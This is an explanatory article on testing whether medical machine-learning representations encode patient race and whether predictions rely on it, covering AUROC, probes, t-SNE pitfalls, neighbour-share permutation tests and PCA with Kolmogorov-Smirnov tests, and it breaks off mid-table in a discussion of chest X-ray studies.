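# Testing whether patient representations encode race, and whether predictions rely on it

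## Patient representations, race labels and three separate questions

Hospitals and researchers use machine-learning models to estimate, for example, whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or how likely a patient is to return to hospital within a month. Most of these models first turn their input, such as an image, a health record or a doctor's note, into a list of several hundred numbers, called a patient representation or embedding, and then use it to make the prediction. A second, much simpler model can often recover the patient's race from this list, even though race was not an input to the first model. Researchers usually show this in one of two ways. They draw a t-SNE map, which places patients with similar numbers close together, and colour it by race, or they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts race from the numbers.

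The claim that a model's medical predictions depend on race and work less well for some groups needs evidence beyond a positive result. Many papers treat a positive result as a warning of these problems, and a given model may have them.

### From an X-ray to a prediction

Suppose a model has to determine whether a frontal chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The image is a grid of brightness values, about 50,000 of them at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder, which makes up nearly all of the model, passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic to produce the representation. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses encoders of typical size. BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model, produces 512 numbers per image, and RAD-DINO, a radiology model, produces 768.

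The prediction head comes last. In its simplest form it is a single linear layer, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈ + *b*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 0.8 gives 0.69. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the diagnoses in the training data. Each of the 768 numbers need not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise, because the useful information usually lies in combinations of them.

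Developers often freeze the encoder, which means they leave its weights unchanged and train only the head. Sometimes they have to, because they have no access to the weights. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* studies a chest X-ray model that was trained on natural images and then on more than 800,000 radiographs from India and the United States. Outsiders can use this model only through a programming interface, where they send in an image and get back the encoder's output. One frozen encoder can serve many heads, one for each finding, and any information about race in its output is available to all of them.

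For a health record, the encoder converts a patient's history of diagnosis codes, laboratory results and prescriptions into numbers, and the head uses them to predict, say, the probability of readmission. For a clinical note, the encoder is a language model that converts the text into numbers, and the head uses them to predict a diagnosis or an outcome.

### Scoring a classifier with AUROC

The usual measure of such predictions is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. For example, if the model scores two patients with an effusion at 0.8 and 0.4, and three patients without one at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a patient with an effusion and a patient without. The patient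 at 0.8 outranks all three patients without an effusion and the patient at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC works the same way for race, with "recorded as Black" in place of "has an effusion". When there are several groups, researchers commonly compare each with all the others and report one AUROC per group. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it differs from the share of patients the model classifies correctly. If every score rose by 0.1, AUROC would stay the same, although more patients would cross a fixed threshold for treatment.

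### What the race label records

The label that a race classifier learns to predict is an entry in a hospital database. According to the documentation of MIMIC, a large public collection of records from a Boston hospital, its ethnicity field comes from the hospital's system for admissions, discharges and transfers, and the entry occasionally changes between one patient's admissions. In a later version, MIMIC-IV, race and ethnicity share one field with 33 different entries, which researchers then have to combine into broader groups. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* sorts the entries by their first word into White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took each patient's most frequent entry and made four groups, none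 of them Hispanic. Askari and Golnari point out that the race file for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, includes Hispanic patients in the racial groups.

Papers generally describe these labels as self-reported, but this is not always accurate. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* cites studies of American hospitals that found clerks filling in the field from a patient's surname or appearance. It also cites a small survey at two New York clinics in which 33% and 22% of patients described themselves differently from the clinic's entry.

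Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) provide better numbers in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*. They linked the primary-care records of 5.86 million Americans to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. The health records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of these patients and disagreed with the Census for another 8.0%. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients and highest for American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Some of the disagreement isn't error, because intake forms offer different options and people change how they identify. About 6% gave a different answer in the 2010 Census than in 2000.

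A race label in a hospital record is a social category, not a biological measurement, even when it is recorded accurately. American hospitals largely follow categories that the federal government set in 1997. The government's directive, quoted in the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), calls them a "social–political construct" and warns against reading them as primarily biological or genetic. Socially defined groups can still differ in average health, living conditions or the hospitals their members attend, and a model can pick up any of these differences. A classifier that predicts the label well has therefore found something associated with the label in those data, not a biological trait called race.

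The quality of the race labels also affects the measured AUROC. Random errors pull it towards 0.5. Excluding patients with no recorded race, as most studies do, could move it in either direction, because those patients may well differ from the rest.

### The study that set off this work

By 2021 several groups had reported that X-ray models were less accurate for some racial groups than for others, even though the models received only the image. This was puzzling because radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. A team that included Judy Wawira Gichoya of Emory University tested whether a computer could. The team reported its work in a preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), and then in a journal article, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

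The team took nine image collections and trained standard neural networks to predict race directly from the pixels. They defined race as a social, political and legal construct and used the patients' self-reported labels. For chest X-rays they distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, and for most other images only Black and White. They left out groups too small to analyse, and also Hispanic patients, because the hospitals recorded this group in different ways. Race was unknown for 28.2% of patients in CheXpert, 15.3% in MIMIC's chest X-rays and 7.5% in Emory's.

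The networks identified race very well, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The AUROC stayed high when the team trained a network at one hospital and tested it at another. The network trained in Boston scored 0.98 for Black patients and 0.91 for Asian patients at Emory. AUROC was a sensible measure because only 7% of the CheXpert patients in the three groups were Black, so a classifier that called nobody Black would have been right 93% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.5.

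Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. If the networks were merely picking up body size, for example, then body size by itself ought to predict race. It hardly did:

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
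| Chest X-ray image | above 0.95 |

They also held each suspected explanation roughly constant. The AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and between 0.92 and 0.99 within bands of body-mass index.

These checks rule out the simplest explanations but leave others open. A dozen or so disease labels summarize a person's health only crudely, and the team conceded that many small differences could together account for part of the result. A supplementary result is consistent with this, as the AUROC was only 0.75 after training on a version of MIMIC with equal disease distribution. Some of the drop may be because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images. Other kinds of image have also given weaker results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age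 and sex well but race much less well, and the race predictions did not carry over to other institutions.

Gichoya and colleagues also tested the networks on deliberately degraded images. When they filtered out fine detail, performance fell sharply only once the images were visibly degraded. When they instead removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the networks could still predict race from images that the team's radiologists could not identify as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide bone density made almost no difference. Blacking out any one of nine squares of the image also made little difference, so the signal is not confined to one organ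 or a marker in the corner.

These results all come from networks that the team trained to predict race. Such a network can tune every layer to that task, so its success shows that the image contains the information, but a network trained to find disease might discard it. In a more direct test, reported in the preprint, the team took a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC's X-rays, removed its last layer, froze the rest and trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients, well below 0.98 but far above chance. The journal version's list of experiments omits this test. Later work on frozen encoders has mostly found values in this range or lower. Askari and Golnari's three encoders scored 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78.

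### Encoding, reliance and unequal errors

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance", and that they had established no new disparities in model performance. But they also concluded in their discussion that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". No experiment in the study tested this. The team inferred it from their own finding and earlier reports of unequal accuracy.

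Three questions need separate answers. The first is whether the representation encodes race, which it does if a classifier can recover race from it better than chance. The second is whether predictions rely on race, which they do if changing the race information in the representation would change the predictions. The third is whether errors differ by race, which an auditor can check by counting the missed diagnoses and false alarms in each group, without access to the representation.

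A representation can encode race without the predictions relying on it. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 for patients recorded as Black and 0 for patients recorded as White, and the second rises with the amount of fluid around the lung. This representation encodes race perfectly, but if the head has weights 0 and 2, changing the first number does not change the predictions. With weights 0.5 and 2, the predictions do rely on race, and two patients with equal fluid but different recorded race get different probabilities. In a real model, the race information is spread over hundreds of numbers, most of which also carry medical information, so inspecting the weights is not enough to tell whether the predictions rely on race.

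Unequal errors can occur even with the head that gives race no weight. If one group's X-rays come more often from a portable machine that shows fluid poorly, the model will miss more effusions in that group. Whether a racial difference appears also depends on the metric. Across 299 chest X-ray models, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found no significant racial difference in AUROC, but it found a significant difference in false-positive rates for 259 models on MIMIC data and 140 on CheXpert.

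Much of the literature nonetheless infers answers to the other two questions from encoding alone. *On the Difficulty of Disentangling Race in Representations of Clinical Notes*, an extended abstract on models that process doctors' notes, states that representations implicitly encode race, "which in turn implies that such models may exhibit biases" and may worsen disparities in practice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that an X-ray model called CheXzero had larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses than radiologists had. It also encoded race, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients, while three radiologists did only slightly better than chance. They suggested that the encoding could explain the missed diagnoses. Kim and colleagues describe an "implicit three-step pipeline" from encoding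 to biased predictions to unequal performance, and observe that the link from encoding to biased predictions has had little direct testing. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, makes the same criticism of earlier audits.

A head cannot use information that the representation lacks, so a model whose representation held no trace of race could not rely on race. But a representation can encode race without the model relying on it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) notes that models' ability to learn to identify race does not necessarily imply that they exploit it. Reliance is also not always a fault, and the extended abstract on doctors' notes itself accepts that demographic information should inform some clinical predictions.

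Maps, group comparisons and probes provide evidence about whether a model's patient representations encode race. To test whether its predictions rely on that information, an auditor has to remove it, check whether the predictions change, and then determine whether the removal also took away signs of illness or traces of the scanner. To test for a link to unequal errors, the auditor has to measure the errors before and after the removal.

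## Drawing and reading a t-SNE map of patients

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, the method behind t-SNE maps. The method represents each patient as one dot, without using race labels. The auditor then colours the dots by race. If dots of one colour cluster together, and this isn't due to chance, the representation must contain something associated with race. Many of the other conclusions readers draw from a map are less secure because of how the algorithm works.

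### From distances to dots

The algorithm starts with the distance between each pair of patients. It subtracts one patient's list of numbers from the other's, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives the squared distance *d*². It then turns distances into probabilities. Starting from patient *i*, the probability of picking patient *j* as a neighbour is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

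where the sum runs over all patients except *i*, and σᵢ is the width of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on patient *i*.

Take a patient with only three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. With a width of 1, the three exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. The nearest neighbour therefore has a probability of 0.607/0.753, or 0.81. A narrower curve gives nearly everything to the nearest neighbour, and a wider one shares the probability out:

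| Width σ | Neighbour at 1 | Neighbour at 4 | Neighbour at 9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.79 |

The last column is the perplexity, 2 to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy of the probabilities. It works like a count of effective neighbours, so three equally likely neighbours would give exactly 3. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole map, typically between 5 and 50 according to van der Maaten and Hinton, and the algorithm searches for the curve width that gives each patient that perplexity. Patients in crowded regions therefore get narrower curves than patients in sparse regions.

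The algorithm then averages the two probabilities, because *i* may be a likelier neighbour for *j* than *j* is for *i*, and divides by the number of patients, *n*, giving *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / (2*n*). Each patient's values of *p*ᵢⱼ add up to at least 1/(2*n*), so even a patient who is far from everybody still affects the map.

Next, each patient gets a position *y* on the page, at first a random one near the centre. A second set of probabilities describes how close the dots are:

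*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ|²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. This is a Student-t curve, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a page has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, which is impossible on a flat map, and moderately distant points end up crushed together in the middle. Suppose that two dots should have a hundredth of the similarity of two dots that coincide. A Gaussian, exp(−*d*²), would put them 2.1 units apart, and the Student-t curve puts them 9.9 units apart. The extra distance lets gaps open up between groups, so some of the white space on a t-SNE map comes from the choice of curve.

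Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to make the two sets of probabilities agree. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ), which penalises separating similar patients much more than placing dissimilar patients together. If two patients have *p* = 0.1 but lie so far apart on the page that *q* = 0.01, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, to *C*. If instead *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, the pair adds −0.02. Placing dissimilar patients together is penalised only because it leaves less probability for other pairs.

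The dots stop moving when no small step lowers the loss. Many arrangements meet that condition, so a different random start can produce a different map from the same patients.

### Choices that change the picture

For an audit of predictions, the natural layer to plot is the one that feeds the prediction head, because earlier layers may hold information that later layers discard.

Each patient should contribute one image. In *On Learning Associations of Faces and Voices*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018) trained networks to match people's faces with their voices, drew a t-SNE map with 100 samples from each of ten people, and found that the dots clustered by person. In a hospital dataset, forty X-rays from one patient can likewise form a small island of a single colour because they all come from the same person.

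Group sizes also affect how easy the map is to read. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, used hospital records of 76,099 Caucasian, 19,210 African American, 2,037 Hispanic and 641 Asian patients with diabetes. A random sample of 2,000 from these records would contain about 13 Asian patients. That is too few to fill a neighbourhood at a perplexity of 30, even if their representations were almost identical, and a reader would struggle to find them. Sampling equal numbers from each group solves both problems. The plotting software should also draw the dots in random order so that the last group doesn't cover the others.

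An auditor should try several perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 50, and several random seeds, and publish all the maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running t-SNE several times and keeping the best map, because the purpose is to see structure in the data at hand. This is reasonable for exploration, but in an audit, choosing the map that shows the clearest racial clusters, or the most thorough mixing, determines the conclusion.

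The auditor should then colour the same map by race, diagnosis, sex, hospital and scanner in turn, keeping every dot in the same place. Colouring it only by race shows whether race is related to position, but not whether other attributes are more closely related to it.

### Cluster size, distance and empty space

Readers of a t-SNE map cannot safely infer that a large cluster is a varied group, that a distant cluster is a very different group, or that a wide gap is a sharp division, though all three inferences come naturally.

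A cluster's size on the map does not reliably show how spread out its patients are, because t-SNE sets a separate width for each patient. If the distances in the three-neighbour example were ten times as large, the squared distances would be 100, 400 and 900, and a width of 10 would give the same probabilities as before, 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A group of nearly identical patients can therefore look as large as a group that is ten times as spread out.

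The distance between clusters is unreliable because the probabilities fall to almost zero for patients who are far apart. With a width of 1, a patient 10 units away has a weight of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², and a patient 50 units away has an even smaller weight. Both are so close to zero that the difference barely affects the map. If three equal groups lie in a row, with the third much farther out, the map may space them evenly. A higher perplexity sometimes restores the proportions, but the value that works depends on the number of patients, and with real data nobody knows the true proportions in advance.

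The gaps between clusters are the most tempting feature of the map to interpret, and also the most misleading. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, traced the problem to the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. If the constant is 100, the three neighbours move to squared distances of 101, 104 and 109. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the nearest neighbour still has a probability of 0.81. But the farthest neighbour, which was originally three times as far away as the nearest, is now only 4% farther away than the nearest.

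Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that any map with well-separated clusters could also have come from data with almost no separation. For measurements of 2,638 blood cells, they built an "impostor" dataset with far weaker clusters, whose map was practically indistinguishable from the real one. They also took 200 points that were all equally far from one another and changed the distances by about 1%. Different changes produced very different maps. In real data with many dimensions, points are often nearly equally far apart, so a visible gap on the map between Black and White patients could correspond to a difference of a few per cent in the original distances.

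Such a gap is still informative. The impostor dataset kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. Earlier mathematical work, which Bergam and colleagues review, also proved that round and clearly separated clusters appear as clusters on the map. But a reader cannot infer a large difference from a clear gap.

A t-SNE map can also hide real structure. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the overall average, which became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. With 2,225 BBC news articles, each converted by a language model into 1,024 numbers, they had to add 220 points to halve a standard score of how well the map separated the topics. Hospital records in which most fields hold imputed averages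 might have a similar effect.

The same study also proved that a t-SNE map cannot show one point as extremely far from the rest, however extreme an outlier it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others. It could hide a small set of patients from an unusual scanner in the same way.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP are common alternatives to t-SNE. PCA plots patients along the two directions in which their representations vary most. It needs no random start, it kept most of the fraudulent records apart, and adding a single point hardly changed its picture. However, it discards all variation outside those two directions, which may well include the information about race. UMAP builds its map from neighbour relations, much as t-SNE does, and in preliminary tests by Bergam and colleagues it had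 most of the same faults. It produced similar maps for the blood cells and their impostor, and very different maps after tiny changes to the 200 equidistant points, though adding a single point affected it less than t-SNE. Because the two methods share most of their faults, finding the same pattern in both maps is only weak confirmation that the pattern is real.

### Clusters that follow something other than race

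Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each. At one, 90% are Black and 10% White, and at the other the proportions are reversed. The hospitals use different scanners and the encoder encodes this difference, but within each hospital race has no connection with the representation. A map coloured by race will show two clusters, each about 90% one colour.

Race can be recovered from this representation because knowing a patient's hospital is enough to guess their race correctly nine times out of ten. But the encoder has captured only the scanner, and if the map were coloured by scanner, each of the two islands would be a single colour. An auditor would therefore need a different remedy than if the model had learned something about patients' bodies or illnesses.

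The face-and-voice study has a good example of such a proxy, although it comes from classifiers rather than a map. Kim, Shin and colleagues could predict whether a speaker was bald from the representation of their voice, with a score of 71 where guessing would give about 50. A voice doesn't directly reveal baldness, but the representation separated men from women very well, and most bald people are men.

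Recolouring the map exposes a proxy only if the data include it and it differs enough from race. If every Black patient had gone to one hospital and every White patient to the other, colouring the map by hospital would show the same pattern as colouring it by race.

### Mixed colours when race is recoverable

The opposite error is to see thoroughly mixed colours and conclude that the representation contains no information about race.

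Kim, Shin and colleagues trained their networks without demographic labels. When they mapped 1,000 random samples from a test set of 250 celebrities, the dots formed clear clusters by gender and a looser pattern by age, but no such clusters by ethnic group. Linear classifiers trained on the same face representations could still recover each of six ethnic groups, with a mean average precision of between 67 and 85, against 50 for guessing. This score measures how well a classifier ranks the right cases first. Some of the scores deserve caution because the groups were so small. The test set contained only nineteen Black people, ten Asian people and one American Indian person, so the classifier for American Indians can only have learned to recognise an individual. The score of 72 for the 189 white celebrities is harder to attribute to a small sample.

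Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models trained on X-rays paired with radiology reports. They plotted representations of MIMIC images with PCA, not t-SNE, and saw no clear pattern by race, sex or age. Yet a small neural network recovered race from the image representations with an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model. The contrast was greater for sex in MedImageInsight, the model whose plots the paper prints, where a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98 although the plot coloured by sex showed no clear pattern.

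One reason may be that the plots included reports as well as images. In most of the models, image and report representations lay far apart, and that gap could easily have taken up much of a two-dimensional plot. Sourget and colleagues also found that the average representations of different patient groups differed only slightly, with the difference spread over many of the numbers in each representation.

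Any method that relies on distances can barely detect small differences of that kind. Suppose a representation has 768 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and the averages of two equally large groups differ by 0.1 on every number. The typical squared distance between two patients is 1,536 within a group and about 1,544 between groups, a difference of 0.5%. Random variation between pairs is about ten times as large as that difference, so each patient's nearest neighbours will come from both groups. But a linear classifier can add up the 768 small differences, and the best possible one would reach an AUROC of 0.975.

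### Maps as evidence of fairness

Despite these problems, some papers use t-SNE maps to show that a model is fair or free of bias.

In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a training penalty that pushes a model's predictions toward the same distribution in two groups. Their datasets were not medical. The best known, Adult, is used to predict income from American census data. They mapped the last layer before the prediction, saw no clusters by race or gender, and concluded that the model had learned its representations "independently of the sensitive attribute".

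The map cannot support that conclusion, for the reason just given. The unequal group sizes also make it harder to judge. In Adult, the ratio between the two racial groups is 1 to 9.2, so a map on which race plays no part would still be about 90% one colour everywhere, and a reader would notice only a very strong pattern in the smaller group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report that the colours remain evenly distributed, but they don't quantify this.

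The paper's results also count against full independence. If the representation were independent of race, every prediction the model computes from it would be too. On the Adult dataset, the average gap between racial groups in positive predictions was 2.2 percentage points, down from 13.5 without the penalty. Some of the remaining gap may be sampling noise, but the result does not show that the true gap is zero. More fundamentally, the penalty acts on the predictions and does not require the representation to lose information about race. The smaller gap is good evidence that the predictions became more equal, and the map adds nothing to that evidence.

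The map in the readmission study has a different flaw. Lu and Xu trained a model on patients of one racial group and tested it on the other three. They used synthetic patients and extra training constraints to help it transfer. In their t-SNE maps, the classes overlap under the baseline, which they take as a sign that the baseline is vulnerable to bias from the group it was trained on. The classes form tighter and more distinct clusters under the new method, which they take as evidence that it captures "causal-invariant features" and reduces variability related to bias.

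The classes here are the outcomes, readmitted within 30 days or not. Tidier clusters by outcome would suggest that the model separates the outcomes better, but they wouldn't show whether it does so equally well for each racial group, or whether patients of different races still lie apart within a class. The measured performance casts doubt even on the claim about outcomes, because classes with distinct boundaries should be much easier to tell apart. On the unseen groups, the new method's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and when the model went from African American to Caucasian patients, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.631.

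This paper's evidence on fairness comes from its tables. With African American patients as the training group, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions fell from 0.207 to 0.066, and a combined measure of differences in error rates fell from 0.182 to 0.057. These numbers could have been the same even if the maps had looked different.

A t-SNE map may reveal little about unequal errors, as a study of face recognition shows. In *SensitiveLoss*, Serna, Morales and colleagues (2020) mapped the representations from a network trained to recognise individuals and found three clusters that closely matched three broad ethnic groups. They then retrained a final layer with extra attention to the groups on which the network did worst. On one test set, the average error fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, and the standard deviation of error rates across ethnic groups fell from 0.93 to 0.40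 percentage points. On another, with groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, the standard deviation fell only from 0.28 to 0.21, partly because errors on Caucasian faces rose.

The t-SNE map of the new representations looked the same as the old one, so comparing the maps would not have revealed the improvement. Serna and colleagues had expected the maps to look the same because they had not tried to remove ethnic information, which they considered useful for recognising people.

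### Counting same-race neighbours

An auditor can measure clustering by race without the map, instead of judging it by eye. For each patient, the auditor finds the *k* nearest other patients in the original space of several hundred dimensions, where *k* might be 10 or 30, and calculates the share of them with the same recorded race as the patient. The auditor then averages this share over all patients.

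The result means nothing until one knows what chance would give. If 80% of patients belong to one group and 20% to another, and race has no connection with the representation, a patient in the larger group will on average have 80% same-race neighbours and a patient in the smaller group 20%. The overall average is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The finding that "68% of nearest neighbours share the patient's race" is exactly what chance produces, though it sounds like strong clustering. In general, the chance level is the sum of the squared group shares. It is 0.64 for the four groups in the readmission data and 0.82 for race in Adult.

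The average should always come with separate figures for each group, because the largest group dominates it. For example, if the same-race share is 0.825 in the larger group and 0.30 in the smaller, the average is 0.72. That is barely above the 0.68 expected by chance, even though patients in the smaller group have 1.5 times as many same-race neighbours as expected.

To test whether such an excess could be due to chance, the auditor can keep every patient's list of neighbours fixed, shuffle the race labels at random, and recompute the share, repeating this 999 times. If four of the shuffled shares are at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, and because the lists never change, it accounts for any patients who appear in a great many of them. It requires one image per patient, because images of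 the same person are likely to be neighbours, which would look like an effect of race. In a very large dataset, even a trivial excess will be statistically significant, so the size of the excess matters as much as the *p*-value.

This test can also check for proxies if the auditor shuffles labels only among patients of the same hospital. In the example of the two hospitals, half of all patients are Black, so the chance level is 0.50, but the observed share would be about 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. With ordinary shuffling, this difference would be highly significant. With shuffling inside each hospital, the shuffled shares would also be about 0.82, so race would explain nothing beyond the hospital. The auditor can do the same with scanner or diagnosis, as long as each subset contains enough patients of each group.

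The neighbour share doesn't depend on how t-SNE flattens the data to two dimensions, on its random start or on how a reader judges the picture. Like t-SNE, though, it stays the same if a constant is added to every squared distance, because it depends only on the order of the distances. A high share therefore shows that patients of one race are consistently a little closer to each other, but not that they are far from everyone else.

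A share at the chance level is even weaker evidence, because nearest neighbours can miss race information that a trained classifier finds. When Sourget and colleagues predicted race from each image's nearest neighbours, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.62, close to guessing for most of the six models. The small neural network, trained to predict race from the same representations, had reached 0.67 to 0.80.

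## Comparing racial groups with principal components and statistical tests

A same-race neighbour share summarises the whole representation in one number, so it doesn't show whether racial differences lie in the same part of the representation as disease. That overlap would make it easier for a prediction head to pick up the racial differences. An auditor can check for it by reducing the representation to a few numbers per patient, usually with principal component analysis, and then comparing the racial groups on each number, usually with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

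### Reducing the representation to components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which patients' representations vary most, without using labels for race or disease. It subtracts the average representation from each patient's, then computes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers. It chooses the weights to make these sums vary as much as possible between patients, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The sums are the patients' scores on the first component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible in a direction at right angles to all earlier ones. If a representation had only two numbers, equally variable and tending to rise and fall together, the first component would be 0.71 times their sum and the second 0.71 times their difference.

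Principal components are ordered by how much patients vary along them, not by how much they matter for a prediction. An auditor can rewrite a linear head as a set of weights on the components, and a component that accounts for 1% of the variation may well have a large weight.

### Testing one component at a time

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the scores of two groups on one component could come from the same distribution. For every possible score *s*, it compares the share of each group that scores *s* or less. The test statistic *D* is the largest difference between these shares:

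*D* = max |*F*₁(*s*) − *F*₂(*s*)|

Suppose five patients in one group score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five in another score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The shares of patients scoring 3 or below are 3/5 and 0. No other score gives a larger difference, so *D* is 0.6. There are 252 ways to split these ten scores into two groups of five, and 90 of them give a *D* of at least 0.6, so the *p*-value is 90/252, or about 0.36. With so few patients, even a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

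With many patients, the opposite problem arises. Take a *D* of 0.02, which is what two bell curves give when their averages differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the groups are equally large, the best possible cut-off on this component assigns 51% of patients to the right group, barely better than a coin toss. With *n* patients in each group, small *p*-values are approximately 2 × exp(−*nD*²):

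| Patients per group | *D* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |

The groups are equally similar in every row, and only the amount of data changes. Even with 1,000 patients per group, a *D* of only 0.10 gives a *p*-value of 0.0001, although the best cut-off at that *D* identifies race correctly for just 55% of patients. An audit should therefore report an effect size next to the *p*-value, such as *D* itself or the AUROC for predicting race from the component score alone.

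The test assumes independent observations, so including several X-rays from the same patient can make the *p*-value too small. It also compares groups on one component at a time, so it can miss groups that overlap on every component but separate on a combination of many.

### Disease detectors at two hospitals

Glocker, Jones and colleagues applied these tools to chest X-ray models in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), later published in a journal as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They combined four kinds of evidence to investigate whether a model that encodes race also uses it.

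They used the same patients as Gichoya and colleagues, with 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on each collection to detect 14 findings from a representation of 1,024 numbers. They focused on pleural effusion and the label "no finding", and set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. For "no finding", a false positive means that the model reports no finding for a patient who has one.

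At these thresholds, the model wrongly cleared 23% of Black and 20% of White patients in CheXpert, and 25% and 19% in MIMIC. But the groups also differed in age and disease prevalence, which alone could shift these rates. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average eight years younger than White patients, and 33% of their X-rays showed an effusion, compared with 41% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test images with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. The rate for Black patients then fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC, so most of the gap came from the make-up of the test set. On the resampled CheXpert images, the model still found a smaller share of effusions in Black patients (72%) than in White (78%) or Asian patients (80%).

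They also tested each model on the other hospital's images and found similar gaps, which they took as further evidence that the test sets caused the gaps. This argument is weaker. In both collections, Black patients had fewer effusions and more "no finding" labels than White patients, so both models could have learned the same shortcut.

Next came transfer learning. Glocker and colleagues froze the disease model's encoder and trained a new last layer to predict race, as Gichoya's team had done. They then repeated this with encoders that had less opportunity to learn about race, and for comparison also trained a whole network to predict race. The AUROCs on CheXpert were:

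| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Frozen, trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
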